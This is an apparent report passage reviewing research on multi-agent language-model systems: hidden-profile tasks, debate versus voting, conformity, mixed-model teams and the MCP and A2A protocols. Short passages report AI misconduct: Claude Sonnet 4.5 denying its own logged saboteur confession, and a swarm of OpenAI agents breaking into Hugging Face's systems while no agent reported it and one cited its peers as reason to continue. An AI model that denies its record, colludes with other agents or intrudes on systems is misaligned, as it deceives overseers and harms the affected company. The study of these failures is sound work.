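Li and colleagues built a set of hidden-profile tasks for language models, called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and a shelter with volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without much privacy and a mudslide on its walking trails. Each agent also has one fact of its own:

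- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. An agent that knows about the river has little reason to think it matters until another agent mentions the dam, so the agents have to share facts before they can tell which ones are important.

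Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families on the 65 tasks in HiddenBench. Each group consisted of copies of one model. After discussion, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group.

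Li and colleagues' choice of tasks explains part of this gap. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only a share of them. This selection ensured low accuracy before discussion, so the informative result is that discussion added little.

Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people:

| Groups | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
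|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The people were worse than GPT-4.1 at reasoning from complete information but better at pooling what each of them knew. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for the people and 31% for GPT-4.1.

A newer model has since done much better on tasks of this kind. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in matters such as hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so most of these groups did worse than chance. The evidence that all four agents shared pointed to the wrong option,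 and discussion usually failed to overcome it.

Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time, so the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models must come from how the agents share facts or respond to them, not from their ability to weigh the evidence. Anthropic describes both problems in human groups, where people either never mention what only they know or don't press it once the others agree.

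Neither study tested groups of different models on these tasks. The failure occurred in all four model families that Li and colleagues tested, so mixing them probably would not remove it. But a mixed group might include a model that is better at asking questions, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which pointed out when another agent's fact was new to it and asked for missing facts. Weaker models tended to agree early.

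### Sharing too little and trusting too much

To find out whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them, Li and colleagues changed how GPT-4.1 groups discussed the same three tasks:

| Change | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Agents know that others may have different information | 36.7% |
| Agents have instructions to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
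| All four agents have instructions to dissent | 37.5% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent states all its facts before discussion begins | 96.7% |

The last row shows that the groups did poorly because their members did not share all the facts they held. Once all the facts were in the open, the groups outperformed even single agents with complete information (73.3%). A summary did not help, presumably because it could only repeat what somebody had already said. Longer discussion did not reliably help either. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and had fallen to 13.3% by 20. These figures come from only three tasks, so the smaller differences may be noise.

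Li and colleagues also report that larger groups benefit less from discussion. Accuracy rose by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but by only 0.6 in groups of seven. This evidence is weaker because they tested each group size on different tasks, often only five per size, and because groups of six gained more than groups of five.

A single dissenter helped groups in HiddenBench, but in *Unanimously Wrong*, playing devil's advocate never overturned a unanimous answer. The HiddenBench groups had the missing facts among them, so an objection could prompt someone to mention them. An objection can't help in this way if no agent has the relevant fact or if all of them believe something false. Dissent is therefore more promising when agents have different evidence than when they share both their evidence and a blind spot.

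Agents can also make the opposite mistake and believe too much of what they hear. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent chose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch lies by checking them against each other. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

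As Anthropic points out, no single level of trust would solve both problems. An agent that is more suspicious of unusual reports will catch more lies, but it will also dismiss the one colleague who knows about the dam. The agent has to judge each report by whether it fits the other evidence and whether its source has been reliable, which are better guides than how many colleagues agree with the report.

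### Identical agents in one workspace

Anthropic also let groups of agents work on open-ended projects. In one run, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate working copy of the project's code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents had all just started, so they probably chose the same name because they had the same model and instructions, rather than by talking to each other.

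Agents made similar choices in other settings too. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to create something impressive, more than half its members built either a compiler or a program for rendering realistic images. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other.

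A duplicate branch name is easy to fix, but a shared strategy can cause more trouble when agents depend on a limited resource. In another experiment, agents had to get their jobs through a queue with finite capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Frequent requests might help a single agent, but they block the system when every agent makes them.

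This matters for oversight because when one copy makes a bad decision, many others are likely to make it too. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. It still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

In the game-building experiment, agents running two older models often edited the same files, then abandoned their changes when these clashed. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files and got most of their changes accepted. This separation prevents clashes, but it may also mean that fewer agents look closely at each other's code. Of the five models in the experiment, only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted.

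### Two searches for software flaws

Copies of a model can also help each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Other agents searched on their own, each in a part of the code that the researchers had assigned to it. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21.

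This is not a twelve-fold advantage, because the two searches had different budgets and covered different ground. The number of tokens that agents use is a rough measure of their effort:

| Search | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agents, everywhere | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Coordinating agents, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | about 4.9 |
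| Independent agents, core code only | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The budget alone accounts for a factor of about four. The independent agents also had to search each project's core directories, while the coordinating agents could look anywhere and made about half of their finds outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when only the core code is counted, but that comparison is imperfect. The middle row includes the tokens that the coordinating agents spent outside the core code, which makes them look less efficient, but they could also choose the most promising places to search, an advantage the independent agents lacked.

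Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the coordinating agents missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found. Both searches used the same model, so copies of a model can find different flaws if they look in different places or work differently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs' failures overlapped more than chance would produce. Nobody can calculate whether the same is true of these two searches without knowing how many flaws the projects contain.

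### Findings and opinions

The forum helped, or at least did no obvious harm, when agents used it to share findings during a search. The students in Zurich shared opinions, and became more confident without clearly becoming more accurate as a group. This difference matters because agents can often check a finding, whereas an opinion mostly just influences what they think.

Suppose five agents each have an independent 20% chance of finding the answer to a hard problem. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the group succeeds that often if the others can recognise a correct answer when they see it. If they can only vote, a majority is correct less than 6% of the time. A group that can check its members' answers can therefore reach its oracle accuracy (how often at least one member is right), which the 15 models that voted on Colombian law could not.

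According to Becker, averaging can cancel out the errors in two estimates, but it cannot turn two poor solutions to a problem into a good one. Adding people to an estimate brings the error of the average closer to whatever bias they share, while adding people to a search keeps raising the chance that someone finds the best solution.

That holds only if the agents don't all take the same path. If all five always succeed or fail together, the group's chance stays at 20%. Becker cites a simulation by Lazer and Friedman in which very efficient communication made groups settle on worse solutions, because everyone copied the best solution found so far and stopped exploring.

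The best pattern of connections may therefore differ between the two kinds of task. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration-exploitation problems* reports an experiment in which 1,620 people searched for and shared information to solve problems. A central core could help because it kept the other participants from passing everything directly to each other, which limited harmful influence. In Becker and colleagues' estimation experiment, a central person instead made the group's accuracy depend on that person's answer.

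In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to give language-model agents the benefits of sharing information without making them all follow one path. Their agents work on the same question in parallel. When an agent has filled a set amount of its working memory, a separate model writes a short note on what the agent has established, tried or ruled out. The other agents can read the note and ask for details, but they don't have to respond to it or agree on anything.

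On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long web searches, this worked better than letting a planner divide the question and merge two agents' reports at the end:

| Model | One agent | Two agents with a planner | Two agents with shared notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36.0% | 44.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.2% | 59.0% | 71.2% |

Some of the improvement may not come from sharing, because the notes also condense each agent's own history. Hu and colleagues also trained the note-writing model to help agents succeed.

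Hu and colleagues also increased the number of Qwen copies from one to eight. Individual accuracy improved until there were about five, and each agent needed fewer searches because it could build on what the others had done. They conclude that the copies continued to follow varied paths, because there was still a wide gap between the most and least accurate agent. This evidence is indirect, since agents can differ in accuracy after similar searches or be equally accurate after very different ones. Comparing the pages the agents visited would be a better test.

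Hu and colleagues also built mixed teams by adding DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi models to a Qwen agent. Agents in these teams read each other's notes several times as often as agents in teams of copies, and a smaller mixed team matched the oracle accuracy of the largest team of copies. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the models' complementary strengths. But all three added models scored higher than Qwen on BrowseComp when working alone, so the mixed teams also had stronger members.

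A finding can help other agents even when the agent that shares it never solves the problem. In one example, three copies were looking for the founding year of a nineteenth-century shop in Shanghai. One wrote a note listing several shops it had ruled out, with its reasons, and suggesting that the right one sold foreign cloth. Another used the list, followed the suggestion and found the correct year, 1853, without adopting the first one's answer. The other two, including the one that wrote the note, gave 1885 and 1848.

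In another run, the shared notes led an agent to favour a hypothesis that violated explicit conditions in the question. A note can contain a mistaken inference alongside real evidence, and an agent that accepts both is in much the same position as one that copies an opinion. Notes work as findings only if they include enough of the evidence for someone else to check them.

Evidence doesn't protect a group from error if its agents give more weight to what other agents say about the evidence than to the evidence itself. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes such a case in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents on models from several companies share a group chat. During a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped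 logs, but Sonnet kept denying it, and some agents could not find the message. By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in its own correct records, and the agent that first noticed the confession had apologised for spreading unverified information. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that using different models doesn't guarantee that one of them will keep believing the facts.

Access to the facts also doesn't help a group if no member reports a problem. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. One agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that agents probably discovered the swarm's message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents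 that found it may have been the least likely to report the swarm.

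## Debates among copies and among different models

Agents in hidden-profile tasks have to talk because none of them has all the facts. Many systems also make agents talk when each already has the whole question. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Designers hope the agents will find each other's mistakes, but a debate can also spread one agent's mistake to the rest. A vote held afterwards can't remove an error that most agents have adopted.

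### How a debate works

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the procedure that most later studies use:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the others' answers, including their reasoning, and a request to give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a set number of rounds.
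4. The group's answer is the one that most agents give at the end.

In one debate, two copies of ChatGPT had to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy made a mistake in its algebra and answered 225. The other answered 595, which is right (175 + 140 + 280). After reading this, the first copy accepted that there were 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, both copies answered 595.

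Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo and two rounds, on 100 problems of each kind:

| Method | Arithmetic | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent that reviews its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote of three agents | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three agents | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Most debates ended in agreement. Some groups agreed on the right answer even though every agent had started with a wrong one, and others agreed on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. Du and colleagues found the models rather "agreeable", perhaps because developers train them on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

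The comparison somewhat favours debate, because three agents debating for two rounds write six answers, while the vote used only three. The four-point lead on school problems is also within the margin of error for a test of 100 questions.

### Why debate may leave the odds unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the improvement comes from the agents talking to each other and how much from voting on several answers. In their mathematical model, talking adds nothing on average.

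Each agent in the model holds a weight for every possible answer. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent, itself included, that gave that answer in the round.

Suppose that ten copies of a model each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. In the first round, six of them answer correctly. Every agent then adds 6 to the right answer's weight and 4 to the wrong one's, and its chance of being right in the next round is

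(6 + 6) / (10 + 10) = 0.6

The larger weights make the agents harder to sway in later rounds, but no more likely to be right. If seven had answered correctly, the chance of a right answer would have risen to 13/20, or 65%. If only five had, it would have fallen to 55%. Six right answers is the average outcome, so the average chance stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because the expected amount after the next bet is always the current amount.

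A vote improves the odds of getting the right answer. If six of the ten agents are right, an immediate vote gives the right answer. If they talk first, each then answers afresh with a 60% chance of being right, and the majority is right only 73% of the time (if a coin toss settles ties). But talking can also produce a correct majority in a group that started with only four right answers, so a fair comparison has to include every possible first round. Across all of them, the vote is right 73.3% of the time without talk and 71.5% after one round of it. Talking makes the vote slightly less reliable because all ten agents' new answers depend on the chance outcome of the same first round, so their errors are no longer independent.

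The theorem assumes that an agent's confidence in the right answer equals the average confidence of the agents it listens to, which is true of copies that all hear each other. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about the group as a whole when agents differ. The theorem also assumes that agents only count answers, so a peer with a bad argument has as much influence as a peer with a good one.

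The second assumption is the doubtful one. If agents could recognise a sound argument, they would move towards right answers more often than away from them, and the average would rise. Du and colleagues describe a debate that seems to fit this. ChatGPT and Google's Bard had to work out how long a 200-gigabyte download takes at 2 gigabytes a minute if a 20-minute restart interrupts it at 40% and the download has to start over. ChatGPT did not count the 40% that had to be downloaded again and answered 120 minutes. Bard made a different mistake and answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT corrected itself and gave the right answer, 160, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced.

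How often this happens is a question for experiments. Choi and colleagues compared votes and debates among five copies of a model on seven benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five agents | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theoretical model predicts. Qwen's two-round debates did worse than its votes only because of arithmetic, where voting got 99% of problems right and debate got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's debates averaged 73.4% and its votes 73.2%. With arithmetic excluded, Llama's votes were still 2.5 points ahead of its debates. Du and colleagues had found debate's largest advantage on arithmetic, so the result depends on the model and the set-up.

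Debate did slightly better in a broader comparison, *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which tested five language models on seven sets of text questions. For four of the five models, debates among three copies were more accurate on average than votes over five separate answers, but by at most 1.3 points. Debates in which one agent had to argue against another did much worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, they averaged 38.2%, while a single agent without any special instructions averaged 51.0%.

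Choi and colleagues also tried to make debates favour correct answers. When they prevented agents from changing an answer once it was right, Qwen's accuracy rose to as much as 83.6%, but this requires knowing the right answers. For a more practical method, they had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, or copy the majority 30% of the time. This raised accuracy to at most 76.3%, about the same as the vote without a debate.

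### What talk does to copies

Debate gives agents both a second chance to think and access to each other's answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effects of the two using teams of ten copies of a model that answered each question over three rounds and then voted. Some teams debated normally. In others, each agent revised its own answer without seeing anyone else's. In a third group, agents read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether a longer prompt alone changed the results.

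The researchers used two difficult tests, one of maths problems with unusually large numbers and one of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic:

| Test | Model | Debate | Revising alone | Reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Maths | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
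| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Multiple choice | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Debate never beat revising alone, though Llama's differences are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. Limiting each Qwen agent to two peers instead of nine reduced token use but did not improve accuracy.

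Ministral's maths results were the worst. Agents with a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' work. By the end, at least one of the ten agents was right on 53.0% of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%, so the team voted against a right answer on 32.3%. Agents solved 100 cases by revising alone that they did not solve by debating. In 56 of them, most of the team had been right before the debate.

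Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that Qwen agents adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time on the multiple-choice test. This probably overstates conformity, because about 87% of the agents on a typical team agreed before the debate, and the measure seems to count agents that kept the majority's answer. When agents read about unrelated problems, the rate was about 25%, which is what chance would produce on four-option questions.

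The change in agreement is better evidence. On the maths test, the share of Qwen agents that gave their team's most common answer rose from 58% to 84% when they debated, and to 73% when they revised alone. The extra agreement did not make the team more accurate.

Agents running a larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, converged even more. After a debate on the maths test, 96.5% of the agents on a typical team agreed. The vote was right on 58.6% of the problems, and at least one agent was right on 59.9%, so even a perfect method for choosing among the ten answers would have gained only 1.3 points. After the agents revised alone, the vote was right on 63.0% of the problems, and at least one agent was right on 70.0%.

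### Unanimous and wrong

In October 2026, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how debate changes what agreement is worth. They ran debates among three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B on a collection of 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. For comparison, the same agents revised their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The table covers questions with a known answer, and all figures are in percentage points:

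| Effect of three rounds of debate | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Change in unanimous wrong answers, compared with revising alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Llama's gain in accuracy could be chance. For all three models, debate increased unanimous errors by more than it increased accuracy.

A group can make more unanimous errors without becoming less accurate. Suppose three agents each have an independent 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. They are unanimous 52% of the time, and only about one in 65 unanimous answers is wrong. Now suppose they talk, and the odd one out always adopts the majority's answer. The majority is still right 89.6% of the time, but every answer is unanimous, and about one in ten is wrong. Someone who treats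 unanimity as a sign of safety will therefore accept wrong answers far more often.

Something close to this happened in the experiment. When three agents started out split two to one and ended up unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

Batra and colleagues extended some debates to twelve rounds. By the end, 94% to 99% of the initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36% when agents revised their answers alone. On questions that had divided the agents, three debaters were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents revising alone. By the effective-number formula, the correlation between agents' errors was 0.90 to 0.97 after debate and 0.21 to 0.38 after revising alone.

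The group can still be more accurate than a single agent, because the shared answer is usually the one most agents gave at first. But anyone who sees only the final answers learns almost nothing from the second and third agents agreeing with the first. Similarly, after the students in Zurich saw each other's estimates, disagreement among them no longer served as a warning that they might be wrong.

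### How a message changes an answer

Batra and colleagues also investigated when agents change their minds. They stopped agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen agents that changed their answer during a debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while revising alone. The difference was similar for Gemma (48.5% and 12.6%) and smaller for Llama (52.4% and 35.4%).

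An agent may therefore decide to change its answer before it writes an explanation for the change. A reader of the transcript could mistake that explanation for a fresh check of the problem.

Qwen did respond to arguments, though. Seeing only a peer's reasoning, without the final answer, moved it towards that peer's answer about twice as far as seeing the answer alone. The argument may still be wrong, but an agent that responds to it is doing more than counting votes, contrary to what the martingale model assumes.

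The same text also had more influence when a label presented it as the agent's own earlier answer than when the label attributed it to a peer. A peer's stated track record mattered more than its status. All three models gave less weight to a peer labeled a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description. In a mixed team, it could therefore help to tell the agents how reliable each model has been on similar questions. But Batra and colleagues used invented track records and did not test whether accurate ones improve a debate.

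Debate also reduces variety on tasks with no right answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, had five copies of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B debate creative tasks such as essays and scientific ideas, with 15 separate runs for each task. Another model rated the results of debate higher than results chosen from first drafts, but results from separate runs were usually a little more alike after debate.

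The researchers then gave each agent a different way of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and showed it only the two answers least like its own. The results were more varied than a single agent's and about as good as those from ordinary debate. The loss of variety therefore comes partly from how the debate is set up, and designers can reduce it without changing the model.

### Mixing the models

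If copies of a model soon agree on one answer, a team of different models might do better, because its members are more likely to start with different mistakes. Du and colleagues tried this on 20 school maths problems. ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard solved 11, while the two together solved 17. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and they did not have ChatGPT debate a copy of itself on the same problems.

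Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They first compared teams of copies with a single agent told to think step by step, using five debate methods, four models and nine benchmarks. No method significantly beat the single agent in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Some methods corrected many wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, while others changed few of either.

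They then mixed the models by choosing GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B at random each time an agent had to write something. The table shows average accuracy over the nine benchmarks:

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' method | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

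With three of the four methods, the mixed team did better than either team of copies. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from questions that only one of the two models could solve, where the mixed team often settled on the right answer. Mixing helped little on questions that neither model could solve. Choosing the models at random may understate the benefit of mixing, since three agents would all start with the same model in a quarter of debates.

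*M3MAD-Bench* reached a more negative conclusion, finding that teams of different models did not necessarily reason in different ways and in most cases performed no better. It also found that debating agents tended to reinforce each other's mistakes, and that valid reasoning from earlier in the debate was often overlooked when their answers were combined.

### Counting effective channels

Yang and colleagues' result that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones, which they explain by the number of effective channels, is among the strongest claims for mixed teams. Counting the true number of channels would require knowing the right answers, so Yang and colleagues estimate it from how much the agents' texts differ. They call the estimate K*, and calculate it in three steps:

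1. Another model turns each agent's full answer, including the reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The similarity of each pair of answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. The table of similarities, divided by the number of agents, has a set of eigenvalues that add up to 1. They show how the answers are spread over separate directions. With λ for each eigenvalue, K* is 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ.

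If two agents' answers have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.1, so H is 0.47 and K* is about 1.4. K* would be 1 if the answers were identical and 2 if they were unrelated. Nguyen and colleagues use the same calculation to measure the variety of creative work.

K* is practical because it works on questions that nobody has answered yet. But it measures differences in what agents write, which may not be differences in what they get wrong. Yang and colleagues varied the models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) and the personas, which are prompts that tell an agent to act as, for example, a mathematician or a logician. On one benchmark, ARC, votes gave these results:

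| What differs between the agents | K* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| Persona | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Model | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Both | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Giving agents different personas increased K* about three times as much as using different models did, but barely improved accuracy. Agents can sound diverse and still make the same mistakes, so K* is a poor substitute for measuring how correlated their errors are on questions with known answers.

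The comparison with sixteen identical agents also depends on what differs. Across all seven benchmarks, these were the smallest teams that matched it:

| What differs between the agents | Agents needed in a vote | Agents needed in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 8 | 12 |
| Model | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two agents in the headline result therefore differ in both model and persona. When only the models differ, it takes four agents.

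Even then, the two-agent vote can't show that different errors cancelled out. If two agents agree, the vote returns their answer. If they disagree, a coin toss is equally likely to pick either answer. The vote is therefore right as often as the two agents are on average. Unless Yang and colleagues' tie-breaking rule favoured right answers, the pair did well because its individual answers were better than those of a typical identical team. The four-agent result is better evidence that differences between models help, because four agents can outvote a mistake.

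Yang and colleagues also found that agents' answers became more alike as teams grew, even when the teams were mixed. Some of this is unavoidable with only three models, since a team of sixteen must include several copies of each.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about mixed teams comes from what researchers compare them with. Zhang and colleagues compared them with the average of the single-model teams, as did Yang and colleagues. A mixed team can beat this average just by following its stronger member some of the time. Someone choosing a system would want to know whether the mixed team beats the best single-model team.

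Zhang and colleagues' figures allow a comparison between the mixed team and the better of the two teams of copies for each combination of the four debate methods and nine benchmarks. The mixed team did better in 13 of the 36 cases, tied in one and did worse in 22. It never did worse than the weaker team of copies. Mixing was therefore a safe choice for someone who didn't know which model was better, but anyone who did know would usually have got better results from copies of that model.

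The mixed team's results also depended on how far apart the models were in accuracy. When the two teams of copies were within five points of each other, the mixed team beat both in 9 of 15 cases. When they were further apart, it did so in only 4 of 21. Two benchmarks show the difference, using Du and colleagues' debate method:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Average of the two | Mixed |
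|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 64.3% | 62.2% | 63.3% | 70.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 75.4% | 57.3% | 66.4% | 71.1% |

The mixed team beat the average on both benchmarks, but on MATH it scored more than four points lower than GPT-4o-mini debating with copies of itself. This is the same trade-off as in the ambiguity decomposition. Some of the differences among the 36 cases are small enough to be due to chance, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single case.

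A single GPT-4o-mini agent told to think step by step averaged 77.0% on the nine benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed debate (76.7%). On the seven benchmarks where a vote is possible, the majority of several such answers was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the mixed debate. The debaters were not told to think step by step, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction improved mixed teams too. A fair test would give every team the same instructions and compare the mixed debate with repeated answers from the best model.

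Different models may also help a team for reasons that have nothing to do with debate. Yang and colleagues measured votes and debates with the same total number of model calls. The table gives the highest average accuracy that each kind of team reached at any size:

| What differs between the agents | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Model | 71.5% | 71.3% |
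| Both | 76.9% | 77.4% |

Using different models added about six points, and adding personas as well raised the gain to more than eleven. Debate added almost nothing in either case. In these experiments, the advantage of a mixed team was already present in the answers its members wrote separately.

This is a reason to collect every agent's answer before any of them sees another's, and to keep those answers even if a debate follows. An overseer could then tell whether three agents that gave a unanimous verdict had each reached it separately or had started out split two to one. Debate would be more useful on problems where agents can check each other's arguments, as ChatGPT did with the download, than on questions where they can only compare opinions.

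### Small models and newer ones

Most of the evidence against debate comes from small models. Choi and colleagues, Bertalanič and Fortuna, and Batra and colleagues all relied mainly on models with about ten billion parameters or fewer, as did Yang and colleagues in their tests of mixed teams. Zhang and colleagues used larger models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, but these date from 2024 and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The rates of conformity and the gain from mixing models could be very different for current systems.

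The few comparisons between model sizes don't suggest that scale alone solves the problem. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen agents agreed with each other more after debate than the 7-billion-parameter ones did, but debate was still less accurate than revising alone. Groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, however, did far better on hidden-profile tasks than groups running on its other models. Those agents had different facts to share, so the result doesn't carry over directly to debates in which every agent has the same question. But it shows that newer models can be much better at using what other agents tell them, the ability that the martingale model leaves out.

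## Common message protocols: MCP and A2A

Researchers who run a debate control every agent in it and can pass answers around in any form, but agents from different companies need an agreed format. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes A2A, which the company launched in April 2025, as an answer to the need for a "common language". MCP and A2A standardise much less than a language does, so their widespread use would not necessarily be worrying even if agents that share a language also made the same mistakes.

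### What the two protocols do

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes how it works. The application that runs the agent, called the host, contains a client, which connects to a server, a separate program that offers access to, for example, a database. The client and server first agree on a version of the protocol, and the server lists its tools. The agent chooses one, the client sends a request in the required format, and the server returns the result.

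A2A connects agents so that one can give another a task. It absorbed a rival, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in August 2025. A year later it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body within the Linux Foundation.

MCP and A2A are now very common. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports more than 110 million MCP downloads a month, but automated systems can download the same software repeatedly, so this is not a count of users. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and the cloud platforms of Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it.

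### One A2A task from start to finish

Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route and delegates the job to another company's agent:

| Step | What A2A fixes | What the agents or their developers write |
|---|---|---|
| The planner reads the route agent's card, a public file about that agent | The file's address and its fields for skills, connection and login | Descriptions of the skills |
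| The planner sends a message | The message's ID and the type of each part, such as text or a web link | "Route Mountain View to SFO, avoid tolls" |
| The route agent opens a task and reports progress | The task's ID and its state, such as "working" or "input required" | Notes on progress |
| The route agent sends an artifact, A2A's term for a result, and marks the task "completed" | The task that the result belongs to | The route |

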